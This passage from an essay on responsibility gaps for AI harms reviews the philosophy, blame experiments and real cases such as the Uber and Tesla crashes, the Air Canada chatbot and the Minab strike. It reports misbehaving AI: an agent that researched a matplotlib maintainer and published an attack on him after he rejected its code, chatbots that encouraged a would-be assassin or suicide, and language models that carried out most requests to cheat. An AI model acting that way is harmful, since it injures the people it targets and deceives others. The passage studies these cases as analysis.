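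List has extended his view of groups to machines. According to *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, he argues in a 2021 paper that some AI systems may be similar enough to group agents to bear a form of moral and legal responsibility. For systems that cannot, Da Silva reports that List's second-best solution is to require somebody to accept strict liability for any harm the system does before it goes on the market.

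This resembles a blank check, but the signatory promises to pay money instead of accepting blame. Kiener's main objection therefore does not apply, because people can agree to pay for damage that is not their fault, as insurers routinely do.

Strict liability also gives developers a reason to look for unknown dangers, which fear of blame does not. Suppose that a search would prevent £500,000 of damage on average but cost £300,000, more than a court would expect a careful developer to spend. A developer that pays only when it is at fault would save £300,000 by skipping the search, whereas one under strict liability would lose £200,000 on average.

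The incentive is weaker for a company that is so rich it hardly notices the payments, or that expects to avoid them because the law is hard to enforce. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci raise both worries and add that a company whose risky conduct happens to hurt nobody pays nothing. It also matters who accepts the liability. Da Silva describes a government that will license a valuable diagnostic program only if one member of the development team accepts responsibility for all the harm it causes. This is unfair even if the programmer volunteers, because she could be ruined by a program that benefits many patients. A company that earns money from every patient and can insure itself is a much better candidate.

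### Holding the machine responsible

Tigard is the most prominent writer to question premise 3. His idea of "artificial moral responsibility" relies on there being several kinds of responsibility, since a machine might be capable of one kind and not another. In *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, he says that holding someone responsible makes sense only if they can understand the demand and respond to it. People adjust how they treat those who lack this capacity or have it in an unusual form. Parents, for example, correct small children without blaming them as they would an adult.

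Present AI agents are better suited to this than the machines of 2004. An agent can receive a complaint, state its reasons and do the task differently next time, so it offers something close to answerability. But its stated reasons may not be what produced its behaviour. Vallor and Vierkant also object that exchanging information is only part of how people hold each other responsible. People need others to accept them as trustworthy, so a surgeon who has to explain a mistake to her patient has a lot to lose, whereas an agent has nothing comparable at stake.

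Some roboticists and philosophers have looked for a machine equivalent of punishment. Champagne and Tonkens discuss the roboticist Ronald Arkin's idea of giving a military robot a numerical measure of guilt. When the number gets too high, a built-in mechanism reprimands the robot. They also discuss Gert-Jan Lokhorst and Jeroen van den Hoven's proposal to either reprogram a violent robot or build robots that can suffer.

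If punishment is only meant to prevent further harm, reprogramming a robot works very well, probably better than prison does for people. But Champagne and Tonkens point out that reprogramming does nothing about the original crime, and a victim's family would see it as a repair. Robots that could suffer would be suitable targets for punishment, but then, as Sparrow argued, there would be no point in sending them to war in place of soldiers. It also seems cruel to make machines feel pain so that people can punish them.

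Legal personhood avoids these problems because a legal person, such as a company, does not need feelings. In 2017, the European Parliament proposed considering "electronic personhood" for robots. Joel Leibo and colleagues made a similar case for AI agents in October 2025. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can grant separately to solve practical problems. On this view, a court could sanction an agent without first deciding whether it is conscious. For example, an agent that traded on its own behalf might have to hold money and insurance, and anyone it defrauded could sue it.

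The most serious objection to legal personhood is that it would shield the people behind the agent. A company could put £10,000 into an agent's account, let it do £2 million of damage, and leave the victims to share the £10,000. A legislature could prevent this by requiring enough insurance or by letting victims sue the owner for the rest. But the owner would then be liable for everything the agent could not pay, and making the owner strictly liable from the start would achieve nearly the same thing more simply. Personhood would be most useful when nobody can find an agent's owner, provided somebody had required the agent to hold money before the owner disappeared.

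Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that both personhood and no-fault payment schemes can draw attention away from designers and managers, the people able to make the system safer. This is a risk but not inevitable, since a country can make an agent pay and still investigate its makers. Personhood also supplies only liability, so a patient who successfully sues a diagnostic program receives money but is no closer to having someone to blame.

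### When a gap is worth filling

All these proposals have drawbacks, and Da Silva asks when the drawbacks are worth accepting. In his account, someone fills a gap when she is not fully responsible for a harm but fulfils the functions of a theory of responsibility, which he takes to be mainly blame, compensation and apology. She takes on only what nobody else already owes, but she still bears a burden she would not have under the best theory of responsibility.

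He proposes six conditions for filling a gap. Matthias's example, in which a carefully made program wrongly diagnoses a healthy patient with cancer, is a useful test of them.

| Condition | The misdiagnosed patient |
|---|---|
| The harm, or the threat of it, is more than trivial. | She went into debt, stopped working and spent a month expecting to die. |
| The gap was unavoidable, or there was good reason to allow it. | The clinic had no pathologist, and the program finds cancers that would otherwise go undiagnosed. |
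| Somebody can address the harm. | Money can repay the loan, but nobody can give her back the month. |
| Doing so would serve a purpose of responsibility. | Compensation and an apology would. Satisfying a bare desire to see someone suffer would not. |
| There is reason to call on a particular person or body. | The clinic chose the program and began the treatment. |
| Nothing else would achieve the same purpose. | A public fund could pay her, but it could not explain the clinic's decisions or apologise for them. |

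If there is a public fund, the clinic should fill only part of the gap, by explaining and apologising. If there isn't one, there is a case for making the clinic or the program's maker pay as well.

The conditions are sensible but leave questions open. Da Silva illustrates the first with a pricing program that occasionally overcharges people by a dollar to rent a film. Finding and repaying them would cost more than they lost. The answer might be different if the program overcharged a million people, and he doesn't say where the threshold lies. The second condition is odd when the harm has already happened, because it is too late by then to avoid the gap. He admits that it applies less directly to such cases.

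The fifth condition matters most. In one of Da Silva's cases, a shipping company gives a middle manager a largely symbolic job with little work and little pay, and its complicated job description makes him fully responsible for every crash. In another, the teams that built a medical program draw lots to decide which team will name the responsible person, and the chosen team votes for its least popular member. Somebody is officially responsible in both cases, but there is no good reason for it to be these people. Champagne and Tonkens would also reject both arrangements, since neither person has the high standing or the free choice that their scheme requires.

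The sixth condition depends on the difference between filling a gap and compensating for it. When a no-fault fund pays the patient, nobody becomes responsible for what happened to her, and Da Silva says the gap is still there. He still prefers the fund if all she needs is money, because it helps her without treating a blameless person as responsible. A payment from the clinic under strict liability is closer to filling the gap, even if the amount is the same, because the clinic was involved.

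She might care about the difference. A cheque from a fund could feel like an insurance payout, whereas a clinic that pays her, explains what it did and apologises has acknowledged that the harm happened to her and that it played a part. But she would still have no one who deserves her anger, because the clinic is blameless and its response does not change that. Premise 5 therefore holds for blame, although people can give her nearly everything else she might want from a culprit.

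## How people assign blame when a machine does harm

The misdiagnosed patient may still be angry with somebody even after learning that the clinic and the designers took every care. How much damage a responsibility gap does depends partly on what she and others do with their anger.

Before he came to welcome some gaps, Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, predicted that they would clash with a human urge to punish. His argument goes roughly like this:

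1. When an agent causes harm, people want to punish it, or whoever is responsible for it.
2. Robots will cause more harm as they take over more tasks.
3. So people will want to punish robots, or the people who made them.
4. Often neither the robots nor their makers will deserve it.
5. So people will look for a deserving target and not find one.

Danaher uses the term "retribution gap" for the mismatch between people's wish to punish someone for harm done by a machine and the lack of anyone who deserves it. He thinks this gap is harder to fill than a gap in compensation, because an insurance fund can pay a victim, while punishment requires someone who deserves it.

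People who believe that wrongdoers should suffer because they deserve to need not see a problem when nobody is to blame for harm a machine does, because no guilty person goes free. Danaher accepts this, but he worries about what frustrated people will do. They may punish scapegoats, as some think happened to Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general executed after the Second World War for his troops' crimes in the Philippines. His communications had broken down, and he allegedly did not know about the crimes. If courts keep finding nobody guilty, people may lose trust in the law, and some may take revenge themselves. People may also become more willing to give up retribution, which its critics would welcome.

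After a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, people there attacked other self-driving cars and harassed passengers who had nothing to do with her death. This may have been something like revenge, and *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) suggests it could be a sign of a retribution gap. It could also have been fear of the cars, or dislike of companies that tested them on public streets.

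Danaher's evidence for the urge to punish came largely from research on how people treat each other. Psychologists have since tested whether that urge extends to machines, mostly by giving people short scenarios and asking them to rate everyone involved.

### Blaming the machine

Sparrow and Danaher both underestimated how readily people blame machines. Sparrow expected people to be reluctant to hold a machine morally responsible, and Danaher thought they would mostly blame its makers instead.

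In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2020) asked 3,315 US residents about a harmful act by an AI program, a robot or a human in medicine or war. On a scale from 0 to 3, the wish to punish averaged 1.42 for the machines and 2.41 for the humans. Respondents wanted to punish the machines even though they thought the machines had little awareness of their actions.

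On average, respondents did not expect punishment to deter the machine or to satisfy a desire for retribution. This is close to Danaher's prediction that people would feel an urge to punish that they could not satisfy. But respondents who expected punishment to work tended to want more of it, so many of those keenest to punish may have felt no conflict. Some may have taken "punish" to mean something like "retrain", but this seems unlikely to explain much of the desire to punish. Although respondents on average thought a machine could learn from its wrongdoing, those who thought so were no keener on punishment than the others.

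In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen later tested Sparrow's own example on 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. Respondents read about a general who sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, and a pilot who bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. Some were told that the pilot was human, and others that it was an AI capable of taking its own decisions. The two groups judged the bombing equally wrong. Respondents held the AI less responsible than the human pilot, but its average rating was clearly above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany, and about at the midpoint in Japan. They rated causal responsibility separately, so they probably did not just mean that the AI had caused the deaths.

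People can blame an AI agent more than the person using it. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told 50 people about an AI that hacked bank accounts after a user asked it to make money. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's blame at 78 on average and the user's at 45. Carro and Lagnado later swapped the roles. A human who chose to hack accounts after an AI asked for money was rated 94, compared with 74 for an AI that did the same for a human.

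People seem more reluctant to blame a machine when the question is about legal fault. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) taught 199 Americans the basics of negligence and had each act as a juror in two cases. Of the 190 whose answers passed the checks, 36% put some fault on the AI itself in at least one case.

Danaher considered whether people would blame robots because they mistake them for persons. He compared this to the sitcom character Basil Fawlty thrashing his broken-down car with a branch. The jurors' responses give this explanation little support, since those who saw more of a mind in the AI systems they used every day assigned hardly any more fault to the AI in the story.

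Respondents blamed the AI much more often when the company running it had also contributed to the harm. Nearly 40% of answers gave the AI some fault in those cases, compared with 10% to 16% in the others. Some of the blame given to the AI may actually be meant for the company, although the cases also differed in what the AI did.

### Blaming the people behind it

Most of the evidence suggests that people blame the machine and keep blaming humans. If blaming a machine excused its owners and makers, sceptics about responsibility gaps would have their own problem, because people who deserve blame would escape it.

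In the bombing story, respondents in all three countries held General Smith more responsible when he had sent an AI than when he had sent a human pilot. The combined rating of general and pilot was about the same in both cases, so part of the responsibility shifted to the general when the pilot was a machine. But respondents still held him less responsible than a human pilot who had dropped the bomb.

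The Americans whom Lima and colleagues surveyed held the machine responsible, along with others who could be made legally liable for it, such as its manufacturer. The respondents thought the machine and these other parties all deserved punishment.

Early experiments on cars found that sharing the driving with a human could reduce the blame a machine received. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) described cases in which a car with two drivers, one in charge and one ready to intervene, killed a pedestrian. When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver about equally whether it was a human or a machine. When both drivers made mistakes, people blamed the human more. For the same mistake, a machine in charge of the car scored 57 for blame and causal responsibility if a human had failed to correct it, and 68 if a second machine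 had. These scores combined ratings of the car and the company, so the human's presence helped the manufacturer too.

This resembles what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, in which the nearest human takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. But Carro and Lagnado cite driving experiments from 2021 and 2025 in which people blamed the automated system more than the human. In the experiments for *The Double Standard of Ownership* (2025), however, people never blamed property more than its owner.

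With AI agents, blame seems to depend most on who chose the harmful means. When the user in Carro and Lagnado's story told the AI to hack bank accounts, the user received 87 out of 100 points of blame and the AI 47. When the user asked only for money, without requesting anything illegal, and the AI decided to hack, the user still received 50 and the AI 74. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made almost no further difference.

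Adding a developer who had skipped security tests lowered the user's ratings but hardly changed the AI's. This is reasonable, since the developer's carelessness gives people a better explanation of what went wrong. The user's blame fell from 50 to 28 when Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. That drop is harder to justify, because the user had done nothing different. It suggests that a lawyer might reduce a user's blame by describing the software in more detail.

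Nguyen and colleagues tested how people assign blame when the law does not let them blame the machine. Their jurors divided the fault, then were told that an AI is not a legal person and had to divide it again without the AI. In a case about a leaked manuscript, three jurors each first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company running the AI, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI, but their second answers were very different.

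| Second answer | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company takes over the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Everyone's share grows in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| The victim and the user take over more than the AI's share | 25% | 30% | 45% |

The difference matters because many American courts reduce a victim's compensation by her share of the fault. The victim would be entitled to $90,000 of a $100,000 loss under the first answer but only $75,000 under the third.

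If the company ought to take over the AI's whole share, as an employer takes over an employee's, then some blame went to the wrong party in 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI. If everyone else's share should grow in proportion, the figure is 27%. The lower figure is safer because it does not assume that the company should answer for everything its AI does. Even that figure may be too high, because all the jurors went through the same two steps, and some of the changes could be second thoughts unrelated to removing the AI.

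This is the best evidence so far for Danaher's worry about scapegoats. He feared that people would unfairly blame programmers and manufacturers, but some of these jurors shifted the blame to the person who had been harmed.

### Escaping punishment

Feier and colleagues used real money instead of ratings in an experiment with 149 people at a German university. Participants solved logic puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's pay. The delegate was another participant for some and an algorithm for others, and the algorithm was no more accurate than the humans. The people affected could then raise or cut the decision-maker's pay by up to €4.

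People who used an algorithm that failed ended up 44 cents better off on average than people whose own work failed. Those who delegated to a human who failed ended up only 10 cents better off. Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may help people evade punishment.

The evidence for this is weak. The first difference was statistically significant and the second was not, but the study did not test whether the two differed from each other. A rough calculation from its figures puts the difference between them at 35 cents, with a standard error of about 27 cents. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in five.

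The participants did not seem to be trying to escape blame, either. When the delegate was an algorithm, 56% delegated, compared with 46% when it was a human, a difference that could also easily be due to chance. People delegated mainly when they thought they had done badly on the puzzles, which is a good reason to let someone else's answers count.

A newer experiment also gives little sign that people judge others for choosing to delegate. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), participants were about as generous when a partner had chosen to let a language model decide as when the model had been assigned at random.

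### Whether delegation loosens people's restraint

Königs argued that careless people remain to blame, but people may still behave worse if a machine makes them feel less responsible. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025) with a game in which participants reported ten die rolls and earned one cent per point reported, so they earned the most by reporting a six every time.

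When people reported die rolls themselves, 95% were honest. Honesty fell to about 75% when they had to write explicit rules for a machine that reported for them, and to about 50% when they chose examples for it to learn from. When they only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", it fell to about 15%. Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions make cheating easier because people can get the machine to cheat without telling it how.

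The dial may exaggerate the effect, since only one of its seven settings counted as honest and anyone who moved it a single notch counted as a partial cheat. But the examples had the same kind of effect, and a separate measure based on the reported rolls gave the same overall result.

The use of machines explained only part of the dishonesty. When participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language, they asked for no more cheating from a language model than from a human. In a similar game about declaring income for tax, people told machines to declare 83% of their income on average, and humans 85%. Being able to leave the dishonest part unsaid seems to loosen people's restraint most, and some ways of instructing machines make this very easy.

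Human delegates carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing lost them money. The four language models carried out about 95% of such requests in the die game and 60% in the tax game. Adding a firm prohibition to the user's instructions greatly reduced the models' cheating. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave better. But an organisation that replaces its staff with agents may lose people who would have refused a bad order.

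None of this creates a responsibility gap. Someone who sets the dial to profit because she hopes the machine will cheat is to blame for the cheating. Suppose a hospital manager tells an agent to cut waiting times by any means, suspecting it might delete patients from the list. She cannot excuse herself by saying she never told it to delete them. The experiment suggests she might give the order anyway, because it would feel less like cheating than deleting the patients herself.

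The die game was played for a few cents, so its results may not carry over to a hospital or an army, and it tested dishonesty rather than carelessness. Delegation can also improve behaviour. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) describes a game in which a group has to reach a shared target to avoid a likely loss. People who acted through artificial agents cooperated more. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, describes bargaining games in which people acted more fairly through a programmed agent. One reason may be that people who set a strategy in advance react less to a bad first round.

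So people do not always take less care when they use machines. The design of the controls matters a good deal, and a company can change it. For example, the company could require users to state what an agent may and may not do, instead of letting them set a target and ignore how the agent meets it.

### What blame ratings can and cannot show

Pessimists and sceptics can both cite the bombing experiment as support. Sceptics can say that respondents rightly saw that a general who sends an autonomous aircraft into battle has to answer for what it does, which Sparrow missed. Pessimists can say that respondents blamed a man for a massacre he neither ordered nor controlled, which is the scapegoating Danaher predicted.

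The data are not enough to settle this, because the answer depends on whether the general was careless, and none of the five questions was about that. If he was not careless, the respondents who blamed him were wrong, regardless of how many there were.

Pessimists can object that the blame that went to the AI is as misplaced as blaming the general, and sceptics that it could distract people from a human who deserves it. This blame is less of a problem for the tolerant view. In *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020), Steven Kraaijeveld accepts that people have strong retributive urges but questions whether these urges carry any moral weight. If they do not, people should learn to control them, and a frustrated wish to punish is no reason to ban the machine.

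That is right about what people deserve, but the practical problem remains. Jurors who wrongly blame a victim can cost her $15,000 even if their urge to blame has no moral authority.

The ratings also depend on how researchers ask about blame. Nguyen and colleagues' jurors had to distribute 100% of the fault, so they could not answer that nobody was at fault. *The Double Standard of Ownership* warns that asking about two parties together may prompt people to compare them, and that people asked about only one party might blame it more. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (2026), a study of a fictional legal decision, acknowledges that its measures combine different kinds of responsibility. A respondent who gives a company five points out of seven may mean that it should pay, that it should explain itself or that it did something wrong.

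A better test of Danaher's argument would describe a genuine responsibility gap, tell respondents that everyone involved had taken reasonable care, and let them answer that nobody deserves punishment. If most chose that answer and were content with it, the retribution gap would be small. If most still wanted someone punished, the pessimists would have much stronger evidence that gaps cause harm, but no evidence that anyone deserved the punishment.

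Testing Danaher's prediction about trust in the law would take a different kind of study, because the experiments recorded only what people thought of a pilot, a user or a company just after reading a story or playing a game. They did not follow anyone through a real case in which a court found nobody guilty, so they cannot show whether people would accept the verdict.

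## Who answered for real harms in courts, inquiries and new laws

To test Danaher's prediction, we would need a case in which a machine kills somebody and a court finds that everyone took reasonable care. None of the best-known legal cases about automated systems fits that description, but they still bear on two premises of the argument for a halt. Premise 2 covers fewer cases than pessimists think if investigators keep finding people who could have foreseen and prevented the harm. If victims get payment and explanations anyway, premise 5 matters less, except for blame.

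### The safety operator in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and Rafaela Vasquez sat at the wheel to take over if it made a mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

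The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and switched between the two several times before classifying her as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people who cross outside a crosswalk.

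The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had programmed this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The operator got no warning when the delay began.

The car had room to stop. At 3.9 seconds before the crash, it was about 74 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 20 metres per second. It needed only about 42 metres to stop, even with the limits Uber had set on how hard and how suddenly the software could brake.

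A pedestrian crossing in the wrong place is an easily foreseeable hazard. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them, and had cut the crew from two operators to one. The NTSB listed the company's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the causes. So although the machine was driving, this death does not support premise 2.

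Vasquez was the only person prosecuted. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide, but according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. She had looked down 23 times in the nearly three minutes before the crash, including for five of the last six seconds. The authorities said she was watching a television show on her phone. Her lawyers said the show was only playing on the passenger seat, and that she was looking at a messaging program Uber employees used for work.

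Four years earlier, the Yavapai County Attorney's Office (2019) had considered whether Uber was criminally liable, because the prosecutor in the local county had worked with the company before. In a letter, the office found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part. It gave no further explanation, as the law firm Jones Day (2019) points out. Uber had by then settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019).

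Many people see Vasquez as an example of Elish's moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. Elish's older examples include the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447.

The term fits Vasquez only partly. She had more than a little control, since the NTSB thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But it also called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that seldom goes wrong. Uber had no effective measures against this. A company that pays one person to watch such a machine for hours should expect her attention to drift. Vasquez and the people who designed her job both deserved some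 blame, but only she got a criminal record.

The public still does not know why prosecutors thought Uber's conduct fell short of a crime, and the NTSB report could not resolve that question. The report is the most thorough public account of the crash, but it explains why Herzberg died without deciding who wronged her, because the agency does not assign fault. Federal law also bars the use of NTSB reports in suits for damages.

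### Autopilot and the missing crash data

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury weighed a company's conduct against a driver's. The case concerned Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but leaves the driver responsible for supervising it. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, with his foot on the accelerator, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, killing her and badly injuring him.

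The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) summarizes the pretrial evidence. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the parked SUV and a pedestrian, but it sounded no alarm and never applied its emergency brakes. McGee admitted that driving safely was his job and said he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

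In three months, Autopilot had locked the driver out 23 times for inattention. He would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and resume using Autopilot. Tesla recorded this but did not seriously restrict his use of the system. The owner's manual said the steering feature was for highways and other limited-access roads, but the software let him turn it on along a two-lane country road.

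Fraser and Suzor worried that knowledge and control can end up with different parties. McGee had more control in the last five seconds before the crash, while Tesla had records of his behaviour and could have limited the software months earlier. In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Both could be held responsible, even though neither had all the knowledge and control, because each could have prevented the crash.

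The verdict required Tesla to pay $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and another $200 million in punitive damages (Insurance Journal, 2026, carrying a Reuters report). McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame and that it had shown no "reckless disregard for human life". In February 2026, the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict.

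Tesla has appealed, and Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief on its side in July, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The states want the court to reverse the verdict or, if it will not, to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce Tesla's total from about $243 million to about $170 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also filed a brief supporting Tesla, lists the appeal as pending.

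The plaintiffs nearly went to trial without their best evidence. After a serious crash, a Tesla normally sends the company a file showing what its sensors detected. The plaintiffs began asking for the crash data in May 2023, and Tesla told them it had never received the complete file. In 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the file and found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash.

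In the *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Bloom concluded that Tesla had negligently failed to find the file, but was not persuaded that it had hidden the file on purpose. She ordered the company to pay the costs. Six months later, a Florida state court was harsher, finding that Tesla had wilfully or deliberately disregarded orders to hand over evidence (quoted in CleanTechnica, 2025).

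Without the file, the jury would still have had McGee's call to the emergency services, in which he said he had dropped his phone and was looking down, but far less evidence about the car. Missing evidence can hide a company's part in a death and make the driver look solely responsible. The car's autonomy had little to do with the problem in this case, since its computer had recorded what it detected.

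Other juries may not reach the same verdict. According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the jury in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash cleared Tesla after hearing that the driver who sued had been drinking. Prosecutors have also focused on drivers. When a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in California in December 2019 and killed two people, they charged the driver with vehicular manslaughter.

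### Companies and their chatbots

In 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". In February 2024 it held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt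 about C$812, including interest and fees.

Air Canada tried to create a responsibility gap by blaming its chatbot, and the argument failed at once. The tribunal did not need to know why the chatbot had given the wrong answer. Air Canada could have checked the chatbot's answers against its own policy, and nobody else could have. The case is good evidence that ordinary law can deal with a company that blames its software, but it concerned a simple statement that was plainly false.

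Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, following a suit by Florida in June. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to their complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. The company says it has built strong protections for young users and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

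Much may depend on how the courts describe the harm. OpenAI could not have known which users would ask for help with suicide, or when. But a company with hundreds of millions of users can be sure that some of them are suicidal, just as the makers of Matthias's cancer program could be sure of some false alarms. That makes this kind of harm foreseeable, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI took reasonable precautions or whether the chatbot caused particular deaths. No court has yet tested the states' allegations at trial.

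Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in December 2021, intending to kill the Queen. He had told a chatbot companion on the app Replika about his plan, and it called the plan wise and assured him that he could carry it out. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* recounts that the judge found this encouragement was part of the reason for the crime, but did not decide whether the chatbot was culpable and did not focus on Replika's liability.

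A human friend who had said the same things to Chail would probably have been guilty of encouraging the crime. The case would therefore fit Himmelreich's definition of a gap if nobody behind the chatbot was responsible. The people who built it may have been careless in making a companion that agreed with a would-be assassin, but Chail pleaded guilty, and the judge did not need to settle that question before sentencing him to nine years in custody.

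### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN mission counted 157 dead, at least 123 of them children, and found grounds to believe that the US airstrike was a war crime.

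American forces were using Maven, a targeting system made by Palantir. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Bloomberg reported that the system had recommended the school site as a target.

How much this contributed to the deaths is in dispute. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's account of an internal Pentagon review, which officials had described to Bloomberg's reporters. The headline overstates the review's findings, which reportedly included several causes, among them outdated intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. Newsweek also lists ignored warnings as a cause. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September.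 Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

The Pentagon had still not published its findings by 26 November. In September, The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reported that the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility for the strike. But the military had tightened its targeting procedures, partly by using AI more to check intelligence. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

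If Petraeus is right, Maven was not an autonomous weapon, and the Minab strike was carried out under the remedy Sparrow accepted for the short term, which is to have a person approve every attack. The officer who approved the strike may have been in much the same position as Sparrow's pilot, who had only seconds to act on an AI's friend-or-foe icons. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone developer saw the strike as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

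Even if the officer was blameless, other people could still be to blame. According to the reported findings, people left old intelligence in use, cut the staff who were supposed to protect civilians, and ignored warnings. They could have foreseen that this would eventually kill civilians, so it is not difficult to blame them. Convicting them of a war crime would be difficult, for the reasons Human Rights Watch gave about criminal intent.

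Nobody outside the government can say who they were. The families have no official explanation. Military secrecy is enough to account for that, and explaining what happened would not require solving any puzzle about machine agency. In *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, Orenstein (2026) argues that the laws of war require serious study of what happened, to prevent the next failure. Other armed forces and the public can hardly learn from findings that the Pentagon keeps secret.

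### An agent with an unknown operator

In February 2026, an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain it, rejected the change because the project reserved simple tasks like this one for human newcomers. The agent then researched him and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. It later posted an apology.

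Shambaugh did not know whom to complain to. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that anybody can install on their own computer, so no company could switch it off or say who had started it. About a week later the operator contacted him anonymously. The operator called the agent a social experiment and denied telling it to attack him, but admitted supervising it very little. The agent had instructions, in a file describing its personality, not to back down when it thought it was right.

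This comes close to what Matthias described, since the operator apparently neither ordered the post nor expected it. But the operator had given an agent combative instructions and the means to publish, and then left it alone. The operator was careless, because they could have foreseen that the agent might insult somebody. The week in which nobody could name them resembles the case of Lauwaert and Oimann's piece of chewing gum on the pavement, since somebody was responsible even though Shambaugh did not know who.

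Such cases could become common, because an agent can keep working after its operator has lost interest or disappeared. Strict liability for users, which *The AI Criminal Mastermind* proposes for risks that are common knowledge, does not help a victim who cannot find the user. Under maritime law, a court can seize a ship that caused damage and sell it to pay the claim, even when the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) suggests that courts could do something similar with an agent's money or software.

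That would work for an agent that trades on its own account. But Shambaugh's attacker seems to have owned nothing worth seizing, and an operator can copy an agent to another computer in minutes, whereas a ship has to come into port. Requiring every agent to have a traceable registration before it can publish or spend money would help more, if websites and payment companies enforced it. It would also make anonymous publishing harder for people who have good reasons for it.

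### What the new laws change

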